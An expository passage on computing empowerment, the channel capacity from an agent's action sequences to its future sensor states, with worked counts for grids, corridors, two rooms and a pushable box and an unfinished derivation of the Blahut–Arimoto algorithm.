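# Computing empowerment exactly in small discrete worlds with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

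## Agents, channels and the definition of empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what it later senses. The agent can be a robot, an animal or a figure in a simulated maze, as long as it has a sensor and some actions to choose from. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is usually expressed in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a way to rate situations without giving the agent a task. An agent in the middle of a room scores higher than the same agent in a corner, whatever its goals. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have since used empowerment as an internal reward, often in approximate form. In a small world with known rules, a computer can calculate it to any desired precision.

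### An agent in a small grid

An agent is in a three-by-three grid of cells surrounded by a wall. At each time step it picks one of five actions: north, south, east, west or stay. A move into the wall leaves the agent where it was. Its sensor reports which cell the agent is in.

The *state* of this world is a complete description of it at one moment, which here is the agent's cell. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. In this room every probability is 0 or 1, but on a slippery floor some would be between 0 and 1.

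Once the starting cell is fixed, the dynamics can be written as a table with one row for each action and one column for each cell where the agent might end up. In the north-west corner, the rows for north, west and stay are identical because all three actions leave the agent in place, while east and south each lead to a neighbouring cell. Information theorists call such a table a *channel* and write it $p(s'|a)$, the probability of outcome $s'$ given input $a$. The term comes from telecommunications, where the input is the signal transmitted and the output is the signal received. In empowerment, the agent sends a signal through the world by choosing an action, and its own future sensor receives it.

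### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$ measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair choice among four cells has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in *nats* when it is natural, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers on empowerment use both units, so readers need to check which one a paper uses before comparing figures.

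If the agent draws its action $A$ from some distribution $p(a)$, the outcome $S'$ is uncertain too. Some of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the action, and some may come from noise in the world. The conditional entropy $H(S'|A)$ is the part that remains, on average, once one knows the action. *Mutual information* is the difference:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'|A) = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'|a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,p(s'|b)}$$

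Mutual information measures how much knowing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the action. It is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. Without the subtraction, a world that moves the agent at random would score highly even if the agent's actions had no effect.

A case with two actions shows the arithmetic. Leave the agent only stay and east, and make the floor slippery. Stay keeps the agent in its cell for certain. East carries it one cell over with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it was. If the agent picks each action half the time, it moves on one occasion in four, which gives $H(S') = 0.811$ bits. Knowing that the action was stay removes all doubt about the outcome, and knowing that it was east leaves a full bit, so $H(S'|A) = 0.5$. The mutual information is 0.311 bits. Other mixtures of the two actions give other values:

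| Chance of choosing east | Chance of moving | $H(S')$ | $H(S'\mid A)$ | $I(A;S')$ in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.544 | 0.25 | 0.294 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.722 | 0.40 | 0.322 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.811 | 0.50 | 0.311 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.954 | 0.75 | 0.204 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent that always chooses east produces the most uncertain outcome, but that outcome reveals nothing about its choice, because it never chooses anything else. The best mixture uses the noisy action a little less than half the time.

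*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution over inputs can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

The capacity here is 0.322 bits, or 0.223 nats. On a dry floor, where east always works, it would be 1 bit. Stanford's *Lecture 9*, from a course on information theory, shows that capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of either the number of inputs or the number of outputs. The same notes state that mutual information is a concave function of $p(a)$. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and a procedure that keeps climbing will reach it.

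Raising 2 to the power of the capacity in bits gives an *effective number of outcomes*, which is 2 on the dry floor and 1.25 on the slippery one. No agent can choose among 1.25 places, so the fraction has a meaning only over many repetitions. If an agent could start from the same cell again and again, it could encode a long message in its actions at any rate below 0.322 bits per attempt, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. This guarantee does not hold for a single attempt. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points to this reading of capacity and adds that in a deterministic world the value is an ordinary count of distinguishable results.

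### The definition

One action is often too few to bring out what is special about a place. So the input to the channel becomes an *action sequence*, a list of $n$ actions fixed in advance, and the output becomes the *sensor state* after the last of them, meaning whatever part of the state the agent observes. The number $n$ is the *horizon*. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

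$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'|s)$$

where $A$ now stands for the whole sequence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, note that one can treat each sequence as a single action with no inner structure. This works because the agent does not look at its sensor until the sequence is over. Letting it look on the way gives a different channel, with a capacity at least as high.

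Empowerment is zero when every action sequence has the same distribution of outcomes, even if the outcome is random. For example, if all five actions sent the agent to a random cell, it would move a lot but have no empowerment. Empowerment reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of sequences, when no two sequences can produce the same outcome. Noise doesn't reduce empowerment in that case. If east moved the agent to one of two cells at random, and no other action could take it to either, the sensor reading would still be enough to identify east without error.

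*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a world with three states and two actions. In one state, both actions lead to the same place, so the effective number of outcomes is 1 (zero nats), the minimum. In another, each action has its own result, so the number is 2, the maximum for two actions. In the third, the possible results overlap, and the number is 1.71.

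In grids, empowerment over more than one step is seldom near the upper extreme. The nine-cell room has 25 sequences of two actions, which would allow 4.64 bits if each ended in a different cell. But there are only nine cells, and moving north then east leads to the same cell as moving east then north. From the centre, the agent can reach all nine cells in two steps, so its empowerment there is $\log_2 9$, about 3.17 bits.

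The formula defines empowerment separately for each starting state $s$. Averaging the channels from all starting states into one table and taking the capacity of that table gives general or context-free empowerment, which can be badly misleading. If pushing a switch up turns a lamp on in half of all rooms and off in the other half, and pushing it down does the opposite, then the agent has one bit of empowerment over the lamp in any given room, but in the averaged table both actions leave the lamp lit half the time and the value is zero. Salge and his co-authors show that averaging can reduce empowerment in this way but never increase it. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* points out that only the per-state version can guide behaviour, since an agent choosing where to go needs values that differ from state to state.

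### From Othello to noisy worlds

The idea started from board games. In Othello, a player's *mobility* is the number of moves available in a given position, and other things being equal, more is better. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper also from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv saw the same pattern in the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is a local indicator of how much the organism could do next. They wanted a single function that covered all such cases and that an organism could evaluate from its immediate surroundings. They suspected that evolution had produced something like it, because they thought death alone was too sparse a form of feedback for small populations to learn from.

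Counting an agent's available actions, or its mobility, works well enough in Othello because the rules leave nothing to chance. Elsewhere, several actions may have the same result, as in the corner of the room, and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of an agent that has a mobility of a hundred but no control, because it cannot tell the results of its hundred actions apart. Channel capacity corrects for both duplicates and noise in one formula, which is why Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as a stochastic generalisation of mobility.

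Klyubin and colleagues count two results as different only if they produce different readings in the agent's own sensors. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page open, but the two actions feel different, so they count as different results for an agent that senses that feeling. Conversely, a neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. An agent may therefore have large effects on the world that its empowerment score leaves out, and the score depends on which sensor the modeller gives the agent.

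The mathematics does not depend on the biological part of the proposal, which is still a conjecture. Salge and colleagues said in 2013 that neither their survey nor the earlier work argued for it conclusively.

### The source distribution, the value and the policy

Maximising over $p(a)$ yields the number $E_n(s)$ and a distribution that attains it, the *source distribution*. This distribution does not prescribe how the agent behaves. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) call it the source and explain that the agent uses it only for internal planning and acts by a separate *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. Ruiz-Serra et al. likewise describe the maximising distribution as a device for scoring the state, with no bearing on what the agent will do.

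Some of the confusion comes from the literature itself. The founding paper remarked that the maximising distribution could be read as the one the agent "should follow" to get the most information into its sensor. This is true, but an agent seeking high empowerment has no reason to do that. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) uses looser wording and calls the same distribution an optimal policy.

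The source distribution that attains the maximum need not be unique, although the maximum value is. In the north-west corner, any distribution that gives 1/3 to east, 1/3 to south, and the remaining 1/3 to north, west and stay in any proportions attains the maximum of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that empowerment is a property of the state, the dynamics and the set of actions, and that changing the policy cannot alter it. The policy does affect the mutual information that the agent's actual behaviour produces, which cannot exceed the empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this mutual information effective empowerment and illustrate the difference with a mountain. A hiker at the peak has high empowerment even while standing still, because many trails lead down. Going down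 by one trail or another exercises these options, while climbing to the peak in order to have them is a different behaviour.

The usual way to turn empowerment into that climbing behaviour is the *greedy rule*: take the action whose successor state has the highest expected empowerment,

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,E_n(s')$$

where $a$ is now a single action and $s'$ the state directly after it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, used this rule with a horizon of ten, so that their agent looked eleven steps ahead in all, one to reach the successor and ten from there. Ties are common in grids, and *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) breaks them at random.

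In the nine-cell room, one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in a corner, 2 bits in the middle of a side and 2.32 bits in the centre. A greedy agent that starts in a corner moves to the middle of an adjacent side, then to the centre, and stays there because every other action would lower its empowerment. The source distribution at the centre gives each of the five actions a probability of 1/5, so an agent that sampled its actions from it would leave the centre on its first step with probability 4/5.

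### What exact computation requires

The sums in the formula run over every pair of sequence and outcome, so both sets must be finite. Continuous quantities must first be divided into bins; Klyubin and colleagues divided the angle of a balancing pole into 101. The transition probabilities must also be known, and they must describe the effects of actions. Records of ordinary behaviour can be misleading about these effects. If a robot drives forward only when the way is clear, every forward move in its log succeeds, and a channel built from that log will be wrong in front of a wall. In a simulated world, the transition probabilities are known because the programmer wrote the dynamics.

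Given the one-step probabilities, the table for longer sequences follows by summing over whatever can happen in between. For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$p(s''|s,a_1a_2) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a_1)\,p(s''|s',a_2)$$

In the three-state world of Jung, Polani and Stone, one action keeps the agent in the first state with probability 0.9 and cannot return it there once it has left. Taking this action twice from the first state therefore leaves the agent there with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If several final states give the same sensor reading, we add their columns in the channel matrix.

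The last step is the maximisation, which without noise gives the logarithm of the number of reachable sensor states. With noise, the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method from 1972 that converges on the capacity and stops at a tolerance the user sets. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv set it to 0.0001 bit in 2008. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still uses this procedure. It lists every action sequence from each state, computes the distribution of observations each sequence produces, and runs the algorithm separately for each state.

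"Exact" describes the arithmetic, so an exact result can still rest on a wrong model. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true transition probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent that wrongly believes a door is locked can compute its subjective empowerment to ten decimal places and still underestimate its objective empowerment.

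## Rooms, mazes and boxes without noise: counting reachable states

In a world without noise, each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach in $n$ steps, so computing it only requires counting those states. The founding experiments of 2005 used such worlds, and readers can check many of their values by hand.

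### Why the capacity is a count

Mutual information is $H(S') - H(S'|A)$. Without noise, whoever knows the action sequence also knows the outcome, so $H(S'|A) = 0$ for every distribution $p(a)$. What is left to maximise is $H(S')$. If the sequences lead to $N$ different sensor states, this entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, and it equals $\log_2 N$ only when all $N$ states are equally likely. A suitable distribution always exists: pick one sequence for each of the $N$ outcomes, give each chosen sequence a probability of $1/N$, and give the rest zero. So

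$$E_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of sensor states that the agent can reach from $s$ in exactly $n$ steps. Salge and colleagues gave this derivation in their survey, and Ji and colleagues restated it as a lemma in 2026.

The logarithm compares drawing sequences at random with choosing the right one. Suppose an agent can reach eight cells and is given one as a target. If it draws sequences from the source distribution and starts again after each miss, it needs eight attempts on average to hit the target. If it picks the right sequence, it needs one. The ratio is 8, and its logarithm is 3 bits. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy worlds, in which empowerment is the average saving, on a logarithmic scale, from committing to a plan.

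Choosing all action sequences equally often almost never makes all outcomes equally likely, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. On an open grid with five actions (four moves and "stay"), there are 25 sequences of two actions and 13 reachable cells. Five of the sequences end in the starting cell, while only one ends two cells north. Drawing the 25 sequences with equal probability therefore gives 3.54 bits of mutual information, which is less than the capacity of $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits.

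The set $R_n(s)$ contains sensor states, which may be coarser than states of the world. If the agent's sensor reports only its row, the sensor can have $2n+1$ possible values after $n$ steps on an open grid, however many cells the agent can reach.

### The open grid and the "stay" action

On an endless grid without obstacles, an agent that can stay put reaches every cell within $n$ moves, because it can wait out any steps it doesn't need. There are $4k$ cells at a distance of exactly $k$ moves. Adding these up from 1 to $n$, plus the starting cell, gives

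$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

which is the count that Klyubin and colleagues reported in 2005. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the number of cells and so adds about 2 bits.

If the agent has no "stay" action, the count drops to $(n+1)^2$. When the agent is at cell $(x, y)$, each move changes $x+y$ by $\pm 1$ and $x-y$ by $\pm 1$, and the four moves give the four combinations of signs. After $n$ moves, each quantity can take $n+1$ values, and every pair of values is possible.

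| Horizon | Cells with "stay" | Bits | Cells without "stay" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 36 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 121 | 6.92 |

At long horizons, an extra action that does nothing adds almost one bit of empowerment. It also changes where walls reduce the number of outcomes. With "stay", an agent next to a wall has fewer outcomes than one in the open. Without it, the agent can still wait by pushing against the wall. Along a single straight wall, this exactly makes up for the cells that the wall removes, so the count is $(n+1)^2$ at every distance from it. The count falls only where two different moves both leave the agent in place, as in a corner, or where its choices are redundant in some other way. In the nine-cell room, an agent without "stay" has four outcomes at $n=1$ both in the centre and in the middle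 of a side, so its one-step empowerment gives it no reason to prefer the centre. All the grid agents below have the "stay" action.

### Dead ends, corridors and junctions

In a maze of long, one-cell-wide corridors, the agent can go up to $n$ cells along each arm that leads away from its position. A cell with $m$ long arms therefore has $1 + mn$ outcomes. For $n = 2$:

| Position | Cells reached | Bits |
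|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 3 | 1.58 |
| Middle of a corridor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Three-way junction | 7 | 2.81 |
| Crossroads | 9 | 3.17 |

A bend in a corridor gives the same count as a straight stretch, since both have two arms. The agent can reach 3 cells from a dead end, 4 from one step away, and 5 from anywhere at least two steps from both the dead end and a three-way junction. The count rises to 6 one step from the junction and 7 at the junction itself.

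Each extra arm adds the same number of reachable cells but fewer bits of empowerment than the one before. As the horizon grows, the difference in empowerment between a dead end and a corridor approaches 1 bit, and the difference between a corridor and a three-way junction approaches 0.58 bits.

The same ordering appears where positions and movements are continuous, so reachable states can't be counted. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded data for a simulated four-legged robot. In a medium-sized maze, the estimate is highest at the two corridor junctions and lower in dead ends and corners.

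### Two rooms and a door

In a corridor maze, a junction has higher empowerment than a dead end until the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from either one. Other comparisons depend on the horizon. For example, suppose two rooms of five by five cells sit side by side, separated by a wall with a door one cell wide in the middle of it, making 51 cells including the door. The table compares the door with the centre of a room and with one of the corners farthest from the door.

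| Horizon | Far corner | Room centre | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 19 |
| 4 | 15 | 27 | 29 |
| 5 | 19 | 30 | 39 |
| 7 | 25 | 40 | 51 |
| 10 | 35 | 51 | 51 |
| 14 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

At $n=2$, an agent in the centre of a room can reach 13 cells, the same as on an open grid and the most possible from any cell. An agent in the doorway has walls on two sides and can reach only 9. From $n=4$ on, more cells are reachable from the doorway than from the centre. By then, an agent starting in the centre can reach all 25 cells of its own room and can gain new ones only through the door, whereas an agent starting in the doorway spreads into both rooms at once. At $n=5$, the doorway has 39 reachable cells, more than any other starting cell, and the centre has 30, which gives empowerments of 5.29 and 4.91 bits.

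The door reaches the maximum value of $\log_2 51$, or 5.67 bits, after seven steps, because all 51 cells are then reachable. A cell at distance $d$ from the door reaches the same maximum after $7+d$ steps. At $n=10$, all 19 cells within three steps of the door have this value, including the room's centre. The gap between the highest and lowest values is 1.04 bits at $n=5$, 0.54 bits at $n=10$ and 0.06 bits at $n=13$. From $n=14$, every cell has the maximum value.

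Which cell has the highest empowerment here depends on the number of steps, $n$. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent locked in a room whose walls are just beyond its next step. Its one-step empowerment is the same as it would be on an open field.

### The maze of 2005

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. The maze had thin walls between some cells, and the agent's sensor gave its position. They published the ranges of empowerment in bits, and raising 2 to the power of a value gives the number of cells the agent can reach.

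| Horizon | Range in bits | Range in cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2.32 | 2–5 |
| 2 | 1.58–3.70 | 3–13 |
| 5 | 3.46–5.52 | 11–46 |
| 10 | 4.50–6.41 | 22 or 23–85 |

At $n=1$, the lowest value belongs to a cell with walls on three sides, where the agent can only stay or leave by the open side. The maximum of 13 cells at $n=2$ equals the open-grid maximum, so from at least one cell in the maze the agent can reach as many cells in two steps as it could without walls. At $n=5$, even the best cell gives access to only 46 cells, compared with 61 on an open grid. The value of 4.50 bits at $n=10$ must be slightly wrong, because 22 reachable cells would give 4.46 bits and 23 would give 4.52.

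They then compared the ten-step values with each cell's average shortest distance to every other cell, a standard measure of how well placed a cell is for getting around. Cells with a low average distance tended to have high empowerment, though cells with similar average distances differed in empowerment. They did not expect the relation to hold everywhere. Adding a predator to the maze, for example, would leave the average distances unchanged, and a map of them would be of little help to an agent trying to escape. Empowerment could take the predator into account if a dead agent's actions are all assumed to have the same effect, which leaves one outcome and zero bits.

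### A box that is fixed or pushable, seen or unseen

In the same paper, Klyubin and colleagues put a single box on an endless grid and computed five-step empowerment for every position of the agent around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's.

| | Box is fixed | Box is pushable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86–5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
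| Agent senses the box | 5.86–5.93 bits | 5.93–7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks the agent's way, so an agent right beside it reaches 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the box's own cell and the two farthest cells straight behind the box, because walking around takes two extra steps. By exact count, empowerment falls in steps as an agent approaches in line with the box: the agent loses one cell at a distance of five, two at four, and three at three or less. The paper describes this only as empowerment falling as the agent gets closer. Sensing a fixed box doesn't change empowerment, because the box's position is the same in every outcome.

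A pushable box never blocks the agent, so if the agent can't sense the box, the agent's position readings are the same as on an empty grid, and empowerment is $\log_2 61$ at every cell.

In the remaining version, the agent senses a pushable box, so an outcome is a pair of positions, one for the agent and one for the box. Action sequences that leave the agent in the same cell can therefore produce different outcomes, even with only two steps. If the agent starts directly west of the box, moving east then north pushes the box one cell east and leaves the agent in the cell north of where the box had been. Moving north then east leaves the agent in that same cell but doesn't move the box. East then south differs from south then east in the same way, as does moving east then west from waiting twice. These three extra outcomes bring the total from 13 to 16, or exactly 4 bits. At five steps there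 are many more such pairs, and the highest value, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 220 outcomes.

Salge and colleagues stress that the sensor gives the agent no new power over the world. Without it, the agent could already bring about all those arrangements of agent and box, but it couldn't tell them apart. Changing the sensor can therefore move the peak of an empowerment map.

Empowerment in this experiment peaks on top of the box, where a move in any of the four directions takes the agent down beside the box, ready to start pushing it. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, who reused this world in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), note that the agent can start there but can never get back. Empowerment depends only on where the agent can go from a state, so a state can have high empowerment even if the agent can't reach it from any other state.

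The box also shows how abruptly the horizon takes effect. If the box is five cells due east, a five-step agent needs every step to push it and still has 61 outcomes. From four cells away it has one spare step, and the count rises to 64. Beyond five cells, empowerment is the same everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues generalised this in 2008, showing that in a uniform grid empowerment grows only logarithmically with $n$, but jumps when the horizon grows to include something the agent can manipulate.

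### Does a local count reveal global position?

To compute its empowerment in the maze, an agent needs to know only where its next $n$ steps could take it, whereas its average distance to the other cells depends on the whole maze. If empowerment reliably tracked average distance, an agent could estimate how central its position is without having seen most of its world.

To test this, Anthony and colleagues treated each possible state of a world as a node in a graph, with an edge wherever one action leads from one state to another. A node's closeness centrality is the inverse of the sum of its shortest distances to all other nodes, so it is high when the other nodes are near. They computed empowerment by counting the nodes within $n$ steps.

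Their first graph was the world with the visible, pushable box. To make it finite, they started the agent on top of the box and followed every possible run of 30 actions, which gave 419,121 states. They compared centrality with empowerment at three, five and seven steps, for states in which the box was at its original position. The second graph was a scale-free network of 400,000 nodes with no physical layout. They built it by adding one node at a time and linking it to three existing nodes, with a preference for those that already had many links. This makes a few nodes hubs and leaves most with only a few neighbours. They tried horizons from two to seven steps on this network.

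In both cases they found a strong correlation, shown in scatter plots without a coefficient. In the network, even two steps were enough to pick out the most central nodes. They concluded that some global features of a world are "coded" locally, in a form that an agent with suitable sensors could use.

The box world is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The grid is uniform apart from the box, so only the agent's position relative to the box can vary from place to place. The graph also grew outward from the box, which would tend to make nearby states central regardless of what the agent could do with the box. Graphs of 20, 25 and 30 steps gave closely related centralities, but all three had the same starting point. The paper also acknowledges that centrality computed on only the local part of the graph would probably have correlated as well.

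Some arithmetic explains why the two measures often agree. Suppose a world has $g$ states, all of which the agent can reach from any other, and the agent can wait. A state at distance $d$ is missing from the count at horizons $0, 1, \dots, d-1$, which is $d$ times in all. The sum of the distances from $s$ is therefore

$$\sum_{s'} d(s,s') = \sum_{n \ge 0} \big(g - |R_n(s)|\big)$$

For the door between the two rooms, the terms are 50, 48, 42, 32, 22, 12 and 4, which add up to 210, an average of 4.2 steps to each of the other 50 cells. Centrality combines the counts at every horizon, while $n$-step empowerment is the logarithm of the count at one horizon. A single count is a good guide to the total only if a state that reaches more cells than another at one horizon usually does so at the others.

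In the two rooms, the ranking of cells by empowerment changes with the number of steps $n$. The door is the most central cell, with an average distance of 4.2 steps, compared with 4.86 for a room's centre. At $n=5$, the door also has the highest empowerment. At $n=2$, it only ties with the middle of a room's outer wall, whose average distance is 6.3, and falls well below the room's centre, so an agent that looked two steps ahead would badly underrate the door.

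Anthony and colleagues found that empowerment tracked centrality less well when the horizon was too short or too long. In the box world, empowerment was constant wherever the box was out of reach, even though centrality still varied. In the network, long horizons let the agent reach nearly everything from nearly everywhere, and the correlation weakened among the most central nodes. They suggested that an agent in an unknown world start with the smallest $n$ and increase it only if it can't see any differences in empowerment. This advice would fail in the two rooms, because the counts already differ at $n=1$ and are higher at the centre than at the door.

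Whatever the choice of $n$, $n$-step empowerment does not reflect differences in the world more than $n$ steps away. A cell beside a locked-off cupboard and a cell beside the entrance to a large hall have the same empowerment if they differ only beyond that distance. Salge and colleagues suspected that the relation needs a world with similar structure throughout, and wrote in 2013 that nobody had even partly described the worlds in which it holds.

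Ji and colleagues have since proved a different link between empowerment and centrality. Their theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Each plan an agent could follow produces a distribution over future states, and the middle distribution is the one that makes the largest divergence between it and any of these as small as possible. The theorem states that this smallest worst-case divergence, a kind of radius, equals the empowerment. In the noiseless case with a fixed horizon, the middle distribution gives each of the $N$ reachable states a probability of $1/N$. Any one certain outcome then has a divergence of $\log_2 N$ from it, so the radius is again the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

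The theorem also covers noisy worlds, but it concerns only what the agent can reach from the given state on the chosen timescale. The middle it describes may not be the middle of the floor. In one of their grids, a key opens cells that are otherwise closed to the agent. The highest-scoring state is the centre of the grid with the key in hand, so an agent that seeks high empowerment fetches the key before going there.

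### When every state scores the same

At $n=14$ the agent in the two rooms can reach every cell from any starting cell, so empowerment is the same everywhere. With a long enough horizon, the ten-by-ten maze would also have equal empowerment in every cell, at $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that know everything and can do everything see no structure in the world, and must enter it in some limited form, as the gods did at Troy, before their actions can matter.

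They also flatten the map by keeping the horizon fixed and enlarging the sensor. If an agent's sensor recorded every action it had taken, no two sequences would produce the same reading. With five actions, empowerment over $n$ steps would then be $n \log_2 5$ bits in every state, whether a dead end or a crossroads. In general, the map goes flat whenever either the actions or the sensor become so rich that the other is the only limit, and that limit is the same everywhere. They wrote that how much power and resolution to give an agent was an open research question.

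Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, ran into the flat map in a grid of their own. They computed exact values at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and at 32 steps the map was almost uniform. Their remedy was to add up the values at many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

$$E_\lambda(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{H} \lambda^{n-1} E_n(s)$$

Here $H$ is the longest horizon and $\lambda$ is a discount factor with $0 < \lambda \le 1$. Once the map is flat, each further horizon adds the same amount to every cell, so the differences between cells from shorter horizons remain.

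Ji and colleagues get a similar effect by making the time of observation random. They also let the agent react to what it observes as it moves, so their values are not directly comparable with the counts above. They tested an eight-by-eight grid with internal walls. With an average delay of 1 step, the opening in the wall and the middles of the two sides scored highly. With an average delay of 19 steps, the high values were around the opening. With a fixed horizon of 19 steps, the agent could probably have reached the whole grid from any cell. With a random delay, some observations always come early enough for the starting cell to matter.

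Schneider and his co-authors present their sum as a way to avoid choosing a horizon. The sum does avoid the flat map, but the ranking of cells now depends partly on $\lambda$, as it did on $n$. In the two-room world with $\lambda = 1$ and $H$ of at least 10, the cell just inside a room, next to the doorway, scores almost 0.9 bits higher than both the doorway and the room's centre. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the room's centre again scores higher than that cell.

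## The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm step by step

On a slippery floor, counting reachable states overstates empowerment. The earlier agent has two actions: "stay", which always works, and "go" (east), which works half the time. It can reach two cells, so counting gives 1 bit. Its empowerment is only 0.322 bits, because half of its attempts to go end where "stay" would have left it.

### What noise adds to the problem

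With noise, the term $H(S'|A)$ in the mutual information is no longer zero. It is an average over the sequences,

$$H(S'|A) = \sum_a p(a)\,H(S'|A=a)$$

so each sequence has a cost in bits, equal to the uncertainty of its own outcome. "Stay" costs nothing and "go" costs 1 bit. An agent that goes more often has more varied outcomes, but it also pays the cost more often.

With two actions, we can find the best compromise using calculus. If the agent chooses to go with probability $p$, it moves with probability $p/2$, and the mutual information is $h(p/2) - p$, where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$. The slope of this expression is zero when the agent is four times as likely to remain in its cell as to leave it, which happens at $p = 0.4$. The mutual information there is $\log_2(5/4)$, or about 0.322 bits.

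Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, so the same approach would mean solving thousands of equations at once. The best distribution also usually gives some sequences a probability of zero, and we don't know in advance which ones. Arimoto (1972), in *An algorithm for computing the capacity of arbitrary discrete memoryless channels*, and Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, independently published a method that avoids these problems. It starts from a guess at $p(a)$ and improves it repeatedly, using only logarithms, exponentials and elementary arithmetic.

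The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm cannot get stuck on a local peak, because mutual information is concave in $p(a)$. Mutual information is the entropy of the outcome minus its conditional entropy given the action. The first term is concave in $p(a)$, since entropy is a concave function of the outcome distribution, which is linear in $p(a)$. The second term is linear in $p(a)$. A general-purpose hill-climbing routine would also reach the maximum, but unlike Blahut–Arimoto, it would need a rule for choosing step sizes and a way to keep the probabilities from going negative.

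### Two easy maximisations in turn

Blahut's starting point was to write mutual information itself as a maximum, so that capacity becomes a double maximum. Imagine an observer who sees the outcome $s'$ and assigns a probability $q(a|s')$ to each sequence that might have led to it. Such a table $q$ is a *decoder*. For any source $p$ and any decoder $q$, define

$$F(p,q) = \sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\,\log\frac{q(a|s')}{p(a)}$$

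The algorithm alternates between finding the best $p$ with $q$ fixed and finding the best $q$ with $p$ fixed, because each step is easy but finding both together is hard.

Suppose first that $p$ is fixed. Bayes' rule gives the best decoder:

$$q(a|s') = \frac{p(a)\,p(s'|a)}{r(s')}, \qquad r(s') = \sum_b p(b)\,p(s'|b)$$

Here $r$ is the average outcome distribution. With this decoder, $F$ equals the mutual information $I(p)$. Any other decoder gives less, and the shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayes probabilities and the decoder's. That divergence, $D(x\|y) = \sum_i x_i \log(x_i/y_i)$, is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. On the slippery floor with both actions equally likely, an agent that moves must have chosen "go". If the agent has not moved, the best decoder assigns probability 2/3 to "stay" and 1/3 to "go".

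Now fix $q$ and look for the best source. Write $g(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\log q(a|s')$, which measures how well the decoder recognises sequence $a$. Then

$$F(p,q) = \sum_a p(a)\big[g(a) - \log p(a)\big] = \log Z - D(p\|\hat p), \qquad \hat p(a) = \frac{\exp g(a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \exp g(b)$$

Only the divergence depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = \hat p$. So $\hat p$ is the best source, and it gives $F = \log Z$.

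The two steps combine into one. Putting the Bayes decoder into $g(a)$ gives $\log p(a) + d(a)$, where

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\,\log\frac{p(s'|a)}{r(s')}$$

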